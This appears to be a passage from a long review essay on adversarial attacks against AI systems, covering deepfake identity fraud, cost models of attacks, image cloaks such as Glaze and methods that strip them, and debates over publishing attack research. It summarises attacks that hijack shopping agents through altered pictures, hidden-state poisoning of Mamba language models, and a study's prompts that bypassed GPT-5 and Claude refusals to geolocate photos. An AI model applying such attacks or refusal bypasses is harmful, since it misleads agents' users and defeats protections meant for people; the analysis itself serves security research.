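In the Chinese case, a government tax office used face recognition to validate invoices before paying them. The thieves obtained photographs of other people and used deepfakes (synthetic pictures or video of a real person) to make the faces respond as a live person would. They then submitted invoices under the stolen identities and collected $77 million. Raff and colleagues take the figure from a 2021 *Wall Street Journal* article.

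This is the clearest misuse of synthetic images against a deployed AI system in these records. The fraud predates the public release of today's popular diffusion-based image generators, so the thieves probably used older software. Current generators can also make convincing faces, and a thief could use them the same way.

A deepfake of this kind works differently from an optimised adversarial example. In the sense used by Song and colleagues, an adversarial example is an input that people and the model classify differently, $o(x) \neq f(x)$. People shown a good deepfake would say that it looks like the owner of the stolen identity, and the face-recognition system gives the same answer. The deepfake deceives by giving the false impression that this person is in front of the camera. It would still count as an adversarial example under a broader definition that covers any input made to cause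 a wrong output.

The thieves needed only the part of the guided score that draws the right person, not the extra term from the system under attack or a stand-in for it. A generator that makes a convincing face is useful to them even if they know nothing about the identity check, and a paper on adversarial guidance would have taught them little they needed.

Training the face-recognition model to resist adversarial examples would not have stopped the fraud, because the model correctly identified the faces it was shown. Raff and colleagues instead suggest using fingerprints or, better, registering people in person and giving them a cryptographic key for signing invoices.

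The distinction becomes less clear once an identity check includes a deepfake detector, because a fraudster then needs a face that both looks like the right person and passes the detector. Pei and colleagues designed their attack to get past deepfake detectors. If these detectors become common in identity checks, fraudsters who already use synthetic faces will have a reason to learn about optimised attacks.

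### The cheapest method that works

Attackers want a result and have no reason to care how elegantly they get it. Gilmer and colleagues therefore argue that researchers who propose an attack should compare it with the other ways of reaching the same goal, including those that involve no machine learning. Suppose that success is worth $V$ to the attacker, that a sophisticated method costs $c_r$ and succeeds with probability $q_r$, and that a simple one costs $c_s$ and succeeds with probability $q_s$. The sophisticated method is the better choice only if

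$$(q_r - q_s)\,V > c_r - c_s$$

If the simple method works at least as often as the sophisticated one, no reward is large enough to justify the extra resources the sophisticated one requires. Knocking over a stop sign, for example, is a simple method that works in any light and from any angle.

Gilmer and colleagues apply the same test to other attacks that researchers had used to motivate their work. For a driver who wants to avoid speeding fines, a spray that makes the number plate unreadable in photographs is more useful than a printed plate that software would in theory misread, because a person may review the photograph. An impostor at a guarded entrance would do better with a good prosthetic mask than with patterned glasses, because the disguise also has to fool the guard. The deepfakes in the tax fraud could likewise have deceived a human reviewer.

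The real attacks that Gilmer and colleagues describe are crude. Video pirates get films past copyright filters by cropping them, recording them from a television screen or hiding them inside a 360-degree video. Spammers put their advertisements into pictures designed from scratch to evade filters. Gilmer and colleagues also collected pictures, including one of a dachshund in a hot-dog costume, that Twitter users had used to fool a phone app that decides whether something is a hot dog. The users apparently did this without special expertise.

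Gilmer and colleagues drew random lines across handwritten digits. Half the time, they needed six or fewer tries to make a well-defended classifier misread the digit. This method uses no gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) responds to the claim that real attackers don't compute gradients by noting that they could make random changes and keep the best ones. Attackers who avoid gradients may therefore still be able to produce adversarial examples.

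Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, partly disagreed with his colleagues in a separate passage. He argued that the number of errors a model makes matters less for security than whether attackers can find the errors easily, repeat them and use them against many models. This is a good objection to treating the effort behind each attack as fixed. A method that takes one person a lot of work to develop can take little work for the thousands who use it afterward. Publishing a paper with working code has this effect, whoever the users are.

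Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who argued that attackers need more resources to build a tool that produces many varied attacks without leaving a recognisable trace than to compute an adversarial example. Berlin was giving an opinion about cybercrime in general, not reporting a measurement. If the same holds for images, cheaper computing only slightly reduces the resources an attack requires, while a published tool could reduce them much more.

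### How common attacks must be to justify a defence

Firms also choose according to cost. Making a model resistant to adversarial examples usually makes it less accurate on ordinary inputs, so the defence is worthwhile only if attacks are frequent or harmful enough. Raff and colleagues express this as a simple equation. Let $A$ be the accuracy of an ordinary model, $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks, and $z$ the accuracy lost by hardening the model. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that the hardened model has the same error rate on attacks as on other inputs. If all errors cost the same, the two models are equally good when

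$$(1-p)(1-A) + p = 1 - A + z$$

which simplifies to $z = pA$. For a model with 95% accuracy that faces attacks in 1% of cases, hardening is worthwhile only if it costs less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, even before counting the extra expense of training. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison of real models in which one hardened model was preferable to an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

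Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the result changes a lot if a successful attack costs more than an ordinary error. A bank may recover a loan it approved by mistake, but a fraudster will have moved the money abroad. If an attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, the same equation allows a loss of 8.7 percentage points of accuracy, and if it costs a hundred times as much, 48 points. To judge whether it can ignore the danger, a firm therefore needs to know how much one successful attack could cost as well as how many incidents have been recorded.

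### Cheaper pictures and the spread of agents

Gilmer and colleagues made their argument in 2018, when image generators were poor and agents that shop or operate a computer were not in common use. The field evidence from Apruzzese and colleagues dates from 2022. Since then, both what an attack requires and what an attacker can gain from it have changed.

Image generators have made pictures easier to produce, which also helps attackers who use simple methods. Someone who wants a fake bestseller badge, a convincing face or a copied logo can now get one from an ordinary image generator in seconds. When simple and more sophisticated attacks both become easier, the difference in effort between them doesn't necessarily shrink.

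Attackers may have more to gain from misleading agents, because a picture that misleads a shopping agent may produce a sale. An advertiser can also show the same picture to many agents, so a reliable method becomes more valuable. For agents built on open models, laboratory results suggest that these gains could make an optimised picture worth the effort, since it succeeded far more often than written instructions. On the two closed commercial models tested with MIRAGE, it did no better than plain text. Attackers who choose the easiest effective method would therefore use plain text against commercial agents, and optimised pictures mainly against people who run agents on open models.

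Simple methods also benefit when nobody is watching the agent's screen, because an attacker doesn't need to disguise an instruction as a natural-looking picture. But an advertising network or marketplace may check what people upload, and it can reject obvious commands more easily than an ordinary-looking product photo. Good filters against plain text would lower $q_s$ and could make an optimised picture the cheapest method left. Raff and colleagues similarly argue that if a company improves only its conventional security, adversarial examples will eventually become the easiest way in.

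It could be hard to detect that a merchant has altered a product photo to make agents choose the product more often. A stolen private key or an emptied account gives the victim a reason to investigate. The altered photo only raises sales slightly, and each customer still receives a real product that roughly fits the request, so nobody has an obvious reason to file an incident report. The marketplace would have to compare agents' choices with and without the altered photo to find out what had happened.

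## Adversarial images used as protection, and the dispute over breaking them

People also alter pictures to escape AI systems that others use against them. An artist may want to stop strangers from training an image generator to copy her style, and a protester may want to stop the police from recognising her face. These adversarial examples protect the people who make them, so a researcher who publishes a way to remove the alterations may be helping the people they were meant to stop.

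A copyist can also run DiffPure, the defensive filter described earlier, over protected paintings to try to remove the protection. The copyist has the advantage of time as well. Someone who attacks a commercial model can submit one picture after another until something works, but an artist publishes a painting once, and anyone who downloads the file can try new filters and models on it for years.

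### Face recognition and abusive owners

Security researchers usually call anyone who interferes with a machine learning system an attacker. In *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020) object that this person may be a protester, or an academic checking whose pictures a company used for training. A photographer at a demonstration might alter pictures before posting them to stop software from automatically identifying the people in them.

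A face-recognition system can't distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber, so a defence that works against the robber also works against the protester. Making the system harder to fool therefore helps whoever owns it, including a government that uses it to suppress dissent.

Albert and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined arms race. Protesters wear masks, and the state adopts software that recognises partly covered faces. The protesters switch to clothing with adversarial patterns, and the state uses a newly released toolkit to resist them. When the protesters print adversarial glasses, the state gives up on faces and identifies people by their irises or the way they walk, which leaves it with a more intrusive system than it started with. No government is known to have gone through these steps, and Albert and colleagues concede that the story may seem far-fetched, but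 they cite published research for most of the techniques.

The usual advice to tell the developer about a flaw first assumes that a repair protects the public, but if the developer supplies an abusive police force, a repair removes the protesters' protection. Albert and colleagues want vendors to turn away customers with poor human rights records and to refuse to harden systems against protesters. They admit that similar voluntary measures have had limited success in preventing abuse of commercial spyware.

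### Hiding a photograph's location

Vision-language models can often use the buildings, plants and light in an ordinary photograph to work out where it was taken. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Wang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) uses a diffusion model to make this harder. At each of the later denoising steps, the method decodes the half-finished picture and passes it to GeoCLIP, an open model that matches pictures to GPS coordinates. It then follows GeoCLIP's gradient to move the latent code towards a false location, while extra terms preserve the picture's edges and smooth areas. GeoCLIP stands in for the vision-language models that the attack targets, and the attack benefits the person in the photograph.

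They tested the pictures on five commercial models. The table gives the share of everyday photographs that each model placed within 1 km and 25 km of the true location. It compares the original photographs with versions altered by either the diffusion method or M-Attack, which changes pixel values directly.

| Model | 1 km: original | 1 km: M-Attack | 1 km: diffusion | 25 km: original | 25 km: M-Attack | 25 km: diffusion |
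|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.1% | 8.3% | 2.3% | 59.3% | 32.6% | 33.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19.4% | 10.5% | 2.3% | 56.8% | 39.7% | 35.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 16.8% | 8.5% | 4.3% | 50.6% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.2% | 13.8% | 3.0% | 61.1% | 40.9% | 46.4% |
| Qwen3-VL Plus | 6.9% | 1.8% | 0% | 29.8% | 18.6% | 18.2% |

The result matters beyond privacy because it shows that diffusion-guided images can mislead closed models released in 2025, whereas Guo and colleagues' commercial tests of AdvDiffVLM covered only products from about 2024.

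The advantage of diffusion depends on the distance. Within 1 km, the precision a stalker would need, it clearly beats M-Attack. Within 25 km, M-Attack does slightly better on GPT-5, clearly better on Gemini and equally well on GPT-4.1, which contradicts Wang and colleagues' claim that their method consistently wins at both distances. M-Attack is also about seven times faster, taking 17 seconds per picture compared with 122 for diffusion.

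Some of the paper's headline figures overstate the protection. On Gemini, the average error rose from 31 km to 343 km, but the median rose only from 18 km to 26 km, so a few very inaccurate guesses account for most of the increase. According to the introduction, the method also moves predictions more than 2,500 km from the truth. Only one of the five models reached that figure, on street-view pictures, and the figure is the distance from the model's earlier guess, not from the true location.

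A stalker could try to remove the protection by cleaning the pictures. Wang and colleagues tested this by running a filter called DiffPure on 150 of the most vulnerable photographs. Cleaning raised the share that GPT-5 located to within 25 km only from 20% to 23%, partly because the filter also destroys real clues. The share for the original photographs was 57%. Cleaning helped Claude more, raising the share it located to within 1 km from 0% to 13%, over half the 23% for the originals. Wang and colleagues left defences designed to survive such cleaning for future work.

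The paper is dual-use. GPT-5 and Claude often refuse to identify where a photograph was taken, so the researchers wrote prompts that bypass the refusals and raised the response rate to 100% for both models. The appendix prints these prompts in full, but the code for the protection is available only on request for academic research, so a stalker can get the prompts more easily than an ordinary user can get the protection.

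### Hiding personal details

A photograph of a living room can also reveal its owner's likely income or occupation. *Imperceptible and Reversible Adversarial Examples against Vision-Language Models for Privacy Protection* (Lu, Li and colleagues, July 2026) introduced CloakDiff, which uses diffusion guidance to disrupt vision-language models' guesses about such details. It steers the photograph's CLIP embedding towards that of an unrelated picture and disturbs the generator's links between words and parts of the image. A second network then hides the original photograph inside the altered one so the owner can recover it.

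CloakDiff made nine open models, including Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL, write captions less like the ones they wrote for the original pictures. In the more relevant test, three of the models had to infer sex, income, education, occupation and marital status. Lu and colleagues report that performance fell by 45%, although the figures in their table give about 41%. LLaVA's score fell from 0.31 to 0.07 for occupation, but only from 0.43 to 0.38 for education. Lu and colleagues report no results for closed commercial models, so the evidence for CloakDiff is weaker than the evidence for the location method.

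The reversible design also carries a risk that the paper doesn't discuss. Anyone with the altered picture and the network can recover the original without a password or other secret. If a photo service used CloakDiff, someone who stole or rebuilt its network could presumably recover every picture the service had protected.

Attack research contributed directly to this work. Lu and colleagues describe AdvDiffVLM as the first use of unrestricted adversarial examples on vision-language models, and they use it as a baseline to improve on. Measured by LPIPS, CloakDiff's changes are about half as visible as AdvDiffVLM's (0.11 against 0.21).

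### What Glaze offered artists

The most bitter dispute concerns artists. A person can copy an artist's style by fine-tuning an image generator such as Stable Diffusion, which means training it a little further on a few of the artist's pictures. The generator can then draw new subjects in that style. In early 2023, *Glaze*, by Shan, Cryan and colleagues, presented a tool that adds a "style cloak", a barely perceptible change, to a picture before the artist posts it. The cloak targets the part of the generator that compresses pictures into latent codes. A cloaked picture gets a code that belongs to a different style, so a generator fine-tuned on it should learn the wrong style.

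Artists were eager for such a tool. Over 90% of those who saw the results were willing to use it, according to UChicago CS's *UChicago Scientists Develop New Tool to Protect Artists from AI Mimicry*. Shawn Shan, the lead developer, said most of the artists his team talked to had already begun taking work down or posting it only at low resolution, which hurt their careers because they find jobs by showing their art. Quite a few chose the strongest setting even though it visibly changed their images.

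Glaze's developers didn't promise permanent protection. In slides for a 2023 security conference, Shan (2023) listed stronger attacks as a future possibility and showed existing attempts to bypass the tool. In the original evaluation, however, raters judged that copying succeeded 96% of the time with unprotected pictures and 6% of the time with protected ones.

### The 2024 test

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. They assumed a copyist who has only protected pictures, 18 per artist, and fine-tunes Stable Diffusion 2.1 on them with a widely available script. They used pictures by five historical artists and five living ones whose work was unlikely to be well represented in the generator's training data.

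Before trying to defeat Glaze, the researchers noticed that it worked much worse than its developers had reported. They discussed this with the Glaze team, which shared its fine-tuning script, and found that small differences between that script and their own were enough to weaken the protection. The Glaze team could not share the tool's code, so the researchers tested the released program, version 1.1.1.

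They then tried four ways to remove the protection. The most effective was noisy upscaling, which adds random noise to a picture and then runs it through a program that enlarges and cleans images. The program learned from noisy examples, so it removes the noise and much of the cloak with it. The other methods were DiffPure, adding noise alone, and a more complex procedure that needs white-box access and worked no better than the simple ones.

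For each artist and method, five people compared ten pairs of pictures. Each pair had one picture from a generator fine-tuned on protected art and one from a generator fine-tuned on unprotected art. The success rate is the share of judgments that favoured the generator fine-tuned on protected art, averaged over separate questions about quality and style. A rate of 50% means the protection made no difference, and a rate near 0% means it worked very well.

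With no attempt to remove Glaze, the rate was already 30%, though the original evaluation implied at most 10% on this scale. Noisy upscaling raised the median across artists to about 40%, and the other two tools did no better against it. The Glaze team had criticised an earlier attack, IMPRESS, for working mainly on famous artists, but noisy upscaling worked about equally well on historical artists (42.2%) and living ones (43.5%). Protection varied a lot between artists, and none of the tools lets artists check how well it works for them.

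Hönig and colleagues also report that a copyist who tries all four methods and keeps the best result always beats the baseline. This comparison exaggerates the copyist's success, because raters chose the best of four pictures and then compared it with a single attempt on unprotected art. The raters were also online workers, not artists. Most artists the team approached were reluctant to help study the tools' weaknesses, although a few agreed that the copies of their own styles succeeded. The researchers argue that ordinary buyers' opinions matter too, since an artist loses sales if customers accept the copy.

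### Whether to wait for a repair

Mist and Glaze both received major updates, numbered 2.0, after the user study had ended. Hönig and colleagues found that their methods also defeated the new versions. They informed the makers of the affected tools before publishing in June 2024, but didn't wait for a fix.

The Glaze Project, the Chicago team behind the tool, confirms that the researchers shared their findings and acknowledges that the attack had significant results on Glaze 1.1. The team says it used its analysis to make short-term changes, released as version 2.1, and was planning a stronger update. It also published examples of pictures on which noisy upscaling works poorly. The team believes the researchers "perhaps underestimate artists' resilience" and the steps artists will take to protect their work.

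Ben Zhao, a computer science professor who helped create Glaze, criticised the study's co-author Nicholas Carlini on a public chat server with 15,000 members. According to Carlini's reply, Zhao accused him of not caring about people or about improving security. In *Why I attack*, Carlini (2024) admits that he breaks defences mainly because he enjoys puzzles, but he also gives a rule for when to publish.

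Whether a researcher should delay publishing an attack depends on how much a fix can help. A website's owner can fix a bug for everyone at once, so the researcher should wait. But if someone breaks a standard encryption method, a new method does not protect files that strangers have already downloaded. Carlini compares Glaze to the encryption method, because a copyist can collect protected pictures today and remove the protection once a technique appears. Delaying publication also leads more artists to post pictures that they wrongly think are safe. His group therefore sent the Glaze team a draft to check for errors, but saw no reason to wait for an update.

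Carlini doesn't always publish quickly. As a student he found a flaw in his university's enrolment system that would have let him change other students' records. He kept it secret for four years, because nobody was available to fix it quickly and students couldn't stop using the system. Artists, by contrast, can act on a warning by posting less or choosing another precaution.

His argument against delaying publication is strong, since a delay only increases the number of exposed pictures, but it doesn't by itself show that publishing is better than permanent silence. If nobody else ever found the method, silence would keep the old pictures safe. The case against silence is that others probably would find it. Hönig and colleagues used tools that existed before the protections did, and Shan's slides show that people were already trying to bypass Glaze in 2023.

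The comparison with encryption is also imperfect, because an artist whose style nobody can copy for two years gets two years of work from it, even if someone copies it afterwards. Version 2.1 may similarly protect new pictures for a while, though the old ones remain exposed. A short delay would have let artists receive the warning and the new version together, though pictures posted in the meantime would have been exposed.

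### Easier ways to remove protection

In 2025, Foerster and colleagues introduced LightShed, which finds and removes several kinds of protection, including Glaze. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes how it works. A neural network looks at a picture $x$ and estimates the pattern $\hat\delta$ that a protection tool added. If the estimated pattern contains more information than a set threshold, LightShed flags the picture as protected and subtracts the pattern:

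$$x_{\text{clean}} = x - \hat\delta$$

A network can be trained to defeat cloaks because they are more regular than the pictures they alter. Training it requires pairs of pictures with and without protection. An attacker can make as many pairs as necessary with the public protection tools, so releasing a tool also helps people who want to defeat it.

Copyists may no longer need specialised software to remove these protections. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave protected pictures to ordinary image generators with a short instruction to remove noise. They tested four open diffusion models and OpenAI's GPT-4o against six protections, including Mist, two hidden watermarks and UnGANable, which protects photographs of faces from manipulation. On UnGANable, the best open model made the person's identity recoverable again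 in 78% of cases. The tests didn't include Glaze.

The comparison with LightShed is less conclusive than it seems. Pleimling and colleagues had 21 people judge pictures from generators trained on Mist-protected photographs of cats. The participants preferred the pictures made after GPT-4o had cleaned the photographs to those made after LightShed had done so in 87% to 100% of pairs, depending on which question they were asked about how well the picture fitted its description. They also rated the LightShed pictures below those from unprotected photographs, which Pleimling and colleagues take to mean that LightShed had failed to remove Mist. But the study found no significant difference in quality between pictures from unprotected photographs and those from protected photographs that nobody had cleaned, so LightShed itself may have made the pictures worse. Photographs of cats are also a poor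 test of whether a generator can copy an artist's style.

The results of attempts to strengthen the protections are more worrying for artists. Pleimling and colleagues added an image generator to the process that computes the protection so that the protection could adapt to it. Even with this change, only 17% of a small set of pictures protected with UnGANable resisted cleaning. They informed the makers of the affected tools and published their code. The code probably adds little to the danger, because anyone with access to a current image generator can already give it the same instruction.

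### When a weak protection helps

Two of the 2024 figures help show how much harm publishing noisy upscaling could have done. A copyist who made no attempt to get around Glaze scored 30% on a scale where 50% means no protection, so Glaze gave some protection against lazy copyists. Noisy upscaling raised the score to about 40%, removing roughly half of that protection. This is a real loss for artists who relied on Glaze, but it is much smaller than the gap between the protection the original evaluation implied and the protection Glaze gave in the test.

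Whether a weak protection is better than none depends on what the artist would do without it. Suppose that posting a picture is worth $g$ to her, that a successful copy would cost her $L$, that the real chance of such a copy is $p$, and that she believes it to be $q$. She posts the picture if $g > qL$. Overconfidence harms her when

$$qL < g < pL$$

because she posts a picture that she would have done better to withhold. If $g$ is greater than $pL$, she is right to post it anyway, and even a weak cloak is worth using unless it spoils the picture.

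Hönig and colleagues worry about artists who would withhold their work if they had no protection, because for them an insecure tool is worse than no tool. Most of the artists Shan's team interviewed had been withholding work before Glaze existed, which suggests there were many of them. But Shan also said that they lost jobs by doing so, so some of them need to post work whether or not the protection is secure. Those artists can keep using Glaze after reading the 2024 study, and they can choose which pictures to post with a more realistic idea of the risk.

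## The arguments for publishing attacks, and how they fare

Hönig and colleagues explained at length why they published their method for bypassing Glaze, but most researchers who publish attacks write much less about that decision. In 2020 the machine learning conference NeurIPS required every author to write a statement on the ethical aspects of the work and its good and bad consequences for society.

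### What authors wrote for NeurIPS 2020

Albert, Delano and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial for Good?*, read these statements to find out what researchers in adversarial machine learning value. They searched the titles of all 1,918 accepted papers for words such as "attack" and "robust", which left 154. They then checked these by hand and kept the 91 that dealt with adversarial examples, poisoned training data, stolen models, or defences against any of these.

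All four researchers read the 16 papers that the conference had singled out for high review scores, and two of them read each of the other 75. They answered a fixed list of questions about every statement and discussed their disagreements. Three papers had no statement, which left 88.

| What the statement does | Papers (of 88) |
|---|---|
| Mostly repeats the paper's conclusions or plans for future work | 58 |
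| Mentions no negative effect | 43 |
| Mentions a security risk | 23 |
| Mentions another kind of harm to society | 13 |
| Discusses the ethics of doing the research | 5 |
| Treats robust models as good, whatever their use | 62 |
| Treats attackers as bad and defenders as good | 38 |

The security risk authors mentioned most often was that someone would use a published attack to do harm. Few authors questioned the aim of making models harder to fool. Only 11 statements made the value of robustness depend on what the model is for, and only 8 rejected the idea that attackers are bad and defenders good. About a third of the 91 papers had military funding, and their authors generally didn't discuss how that might affect the impact of their work. Albert and colleagues conclude that the field's values keep researchers from noticing that attacks can also protect people.

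The counts of what authors mentioned are more reliable than the labels for their values, which required more interpretation. The researchers arrived at the two value labels by reading most of the 16 highlighted papers, then included those papers in the count. The sample also includes defence papers, which may contain no new attack to misuse, so the figure of 23 doesn't mean that three quarters of attack papers ignored misuse. What authors write in a compulsory paragraph may also differ from what they think.

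None of the questions was about whether the authors had justified publishing or suggested a safeguard.

### Three statements compared

Two of the diffusion attacks described earlier, AdvDiffVLM and MIRAGE, come with a short statement of this kind. A third paper, *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026), actually argues for publication, although its attack uses text instead of pictures. The attack targets language models that read a document from start to finish and keep a running memory of it, without looking back at earlier words. A short phrase can overwrite much of that memory. On the model Mamba, seven such phrases lowered the score on a recall test by an average of 62%. The attacker needs no special access or computation and could be an ordinary chatbot user.

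| Paper | Harm its authors name | What they released | Safeguard they offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDiffVLM (Guo and colleagues) | Criminals making commercial systems such as GPT-4V give chosen answers | Code | None |
| MIRAGE (Dai and colleagues) | Hijacking of agents on open models to divert traffic and make illicit profits | Code | Advice to users to approve critical actions themselves |
| Hidden-state poisoning (Le Mercier and colleagues) | Exploitation of the technique by malicious actors | Code and a test set | A notice that the material is for defensive research, and a request to report further flaws through coordinated disclosure |

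In their three-sentence statement, Guo and colleagues write that they want to find weaknesses so that others can build more robust models, and concede that criminals could use the method to cause "serious harm". They don't explain why publication is worth that risk or what a company could do about it. Their attack had worked on the products of four companies, and they don't say in the statement whether they told any of those companies.

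The advice from Dai and colleagues is more useful, because anyone who runs an agent can follow it without waiting for a better model. But it won't stop every attack. In one of their examples the agent clicks a button in an advertisement, and users would hardly want to approve every such click. Elsewhere in the appendix, they advise attackers on which parts of a page would hide a patch best.

Of the three, only Le Mercier and colleagues give reasons for publishing. They say that public documentation lets developers assess the risk, and that secrecy would leave developers unaware of a threat that determined attackers could discover independently. Their safeguard, a notice about defensive research, is only a request, because they released the code under the MIT licence, which allows anyone to use it for any purpose. They also describe publication in a peer-reviewed venue as "responsible disclosure",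 a term that in computer security usually means telling the maker of a product first. They don't say in the statement whether they did so.

### Arguments borrowed from computer security

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) argues that AI researchers took much of this reasoning from debates about software flaws. Its main example is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI at first held back the larger versions because it feared mass-produced fake news and fake reviews, and called the delay an experiment in "responsible disclosure".

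Critics of OpenAI's delay in releasing a language model also used the language of software security. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, and published the code. They argued that malicious people could easily build their own, that defenders needed to study the attack, and that secrecy offers little protection. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised the delay by arguing that such models weren't dangerous. When his own team published a similar model, he said that the danger was a reason for openness. Since he favoured openness in both cases, his conclusion seems to have depended less on his argument about danger than it first appeared.

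Shevlane and Dafoe propose asking whether a particular piece of knowledge helps attackers or defenders more. For attackers, this depends on two things:

- whether they would have the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or getting it from each other
- whether they would read the paper, understand it and have the resources to turn it into a working attack

The same two questions apply to defenders, along with three more:

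- how many additional people would start working on a defence
- whether an effective defence exists, or the weakness is fundamental to the system
- how hard it would be to put the defence in place everywhere

The answers to these questions are favorable for ordinary software flaws. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. The answers are much less favorable for locks. In 2003 a researcher with a background in computer security published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole master-key system, one building at a time.

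Shevlane and Dafoe think that AI misuse is often more like the locks, because it exploits habits that society can't easily give up. For example, criminals used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and no software update can stop people from recognising each other by voice. They tentatively conclude that publication makes security worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than it does for software. They don't consider the other benefits of open science, so their conclusion doesn't settle whether to publish.

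A cloned voice deceives a person, while an adversarial picture deceives an AI system, which its developer can change. The weakness the picture exploits is therefore more like a software flaw. But hardening a model usually makes it less accurate, so the developer may have no good patch to install.

How hard it is to distribute a repair also depends on the target. A company can update a hosted model for all its customers at once, but nobody can recall an open model from the computers of people who have downloaded it. MIRAGE works best against agents that run on open models, and for those agents Shevlane and Dafoe's doubts about software norms seem justified. Hosted products are more comparable to software, at least if the company can find a repair.

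### Would attackers find the method anyway?

Publishing an attack does little harm if attackers will discover the method anyway. Supporters of this argument can point to people who have rebuilt work that others withheld. Two master's students at Brown University made and published their own version of GPT-2 to show how easy it was. Dai and colleagues rebuilt WebInject without the original code, and their version changed one agent's description of its next action in 79.1% of tasks.

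Both groups, however, worked from a published description. Their success shows that capable people can implement the method without the code, but not that they would have thought of it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly argue that many groups may be able to turn a paper into a program, while very few outside AI research could have had the original idea.

The argument also tends to focus on the most capable attackers, such as government agencies, which may not need the paper. Publication matters most to people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a method but not to invent it. A week after the GPT-2 announcement, researchers at Endgame, a security company that Elastic later acquired, made a similar point in *Why we release our security research*. They favoured openness in general and accepted that states could reproduce the full GPT-2,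 but thought that "script kiddies", unskilled people who use other people's tools, probably shouldn't have it.

Researchers sometimes defend publishing by saying that another team will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this reason because every team could give it. They want researchers to ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This is the right question for a conference setting a policy, but it is less helpful to a researcher who knows that a rival's paper is about to appear, because withholding one paper then achieves almost nothing.

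There is good evidence that researchers discover attacks using misleading pictures independently, since several teams have published attacks on agents with similar results. Investigators haven't confirmed a single case of a criminal computing such a picture from gradients, so there is little evidence that criminals discover them too. The lack of confirmed cases also weakens the argument against publication, because criminals who are satisfied with cruder methods have less use for the paper.

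### Do defenders need the details?

Le Mercier and colleagues developed a defence from what an attack revealed. They found that Mamba's loss of memory was closely related to unusually strong activity in a narrow band of its middle layers. In follow-up work, they built CLASP, a detector that looks for this pattern. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, was 99.3% on documents and 91.6% on attack phrases with a structure it hadn't seen before. They tested it on résumé screening, so it may need adjusting for other uses.

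The same discovery also helped the attack. When Le Mercier and colleagues searched for phrases that increased activity in those layers, the best one did more damage than six of their seven handwritten phrases. It would be hard to tell defenders which signal to watch without also telling attackers what to target.

CLASP is strong evidence that studying an attack can lead to a defence, but weaker evidence that publishing it does. The team that found the flaw also built the detector, so they could have waited and published both together. Publication generally adds protection only if someone else builds or adopts a defence because of it. Shevlane and Dafoe also note that large companies employ many AI researchers and may well discover a problem first. But a smaller developer who builds an agent from open components may have no research staff and depend on papers to learn about attacks.

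The Endgame researchers tried to reduce the problem by publishing a defence alongside every attack. One of their releases, a tool that automatically altered malicious programs until a machine learning model classified them as safe, came with the best defence they knew. They also argued that using the tool successfully against a commercial product would take a lot of effort, while attackers had easier options. This argument applies to some image attacks today, but only as long as the easier options keep working.

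Releasing a defence can help attackers too. The Grover team found that when they discarded the articles their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. An attacker with a copy of the detector could do the same filtering before sending anything. Shevlane and Dafoe count this as a reason not to make detectors freely available. Releasing an image filter can also help attackers, as the adaptive attacks on DiffPure showed.

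### Does secrecy create false confidence?

People who don't know about a weakness may rely on a system they would otherwise avoid. This was one reason for not delaying the paper on Glaze, and it also applies to agents that shop unsupervised. A warning is useful to artists who use Glaze and to people who use such agents because both can act on it.

A warning is much less useful to people who can't act on it. Some researchers responded to GPT-2 by proposing to warn society that text might be fake. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that constant suspicion is a burden and may lead people to distrust true information. Elastic favors openness but accepts this limit. It describes generated text and pictures as attacks on human perception, and says there will always be "unpatched" people who are new to the internet.

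Attacks on agents are easier to address in this respect, because the public doesn't have to learn to spot an altered picture. Only the people who build and run agents have to change something, and they don't need the method or the code to do it. An owner deciding whether to let an agent spend money needs to know how often pictures on a page can mislead it and under what conditions. The argument from false confidence therefore supports publishing the finding, but gives little support to publishing anything more.

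Secrecy can also concentrate power, a concern Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) raise in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*. If only a few wealthy companies and countries can see the research, they gain control over how the technology develops, and they can use the risk of misuse as an excuse for keeping results to themselves. A company that kept every finding about attacks on its own product secret would also deprive its customers of a way to check its safety claims.

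### Can others check the claim without the code?

Researchers can make an attack look better than it is by showing only the best examples or by tuning it too closely to the test. The Endgame researchers see this as a good reason to release code and models, because others can then repeat the experiment.

MIRAGE was compared with a reconstruction of WebInject, so some of its large lead may come from differences between the reconstruction and the original. No one can tell how much without the original code. This also matters to defenders, who need to know which attack to prepare for first.

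Replication, however, doesn't require giving the code to everyone. For several months, the Grover team gave the larger versions of their model only to researchers who asked by email. The Endgame researchers suggest a review process for models whose makers consider them dangerous. Reviewers would check the science and, if they agreed about the danger, publish a report that included a way to reduce it.

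But somebody has to run such a system. Whittlestone and Ovadya list the questions this raises: who decides, by what process, and who manages and pays for it. A researcher at a well-known university will probably receive the code, while an independent developer whose agent is at risk may not. Restricted access is still a reasonable answer to the argument from replication, because a few independent teams can confirm a result for everyone else.

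### Does publication make vendors act?

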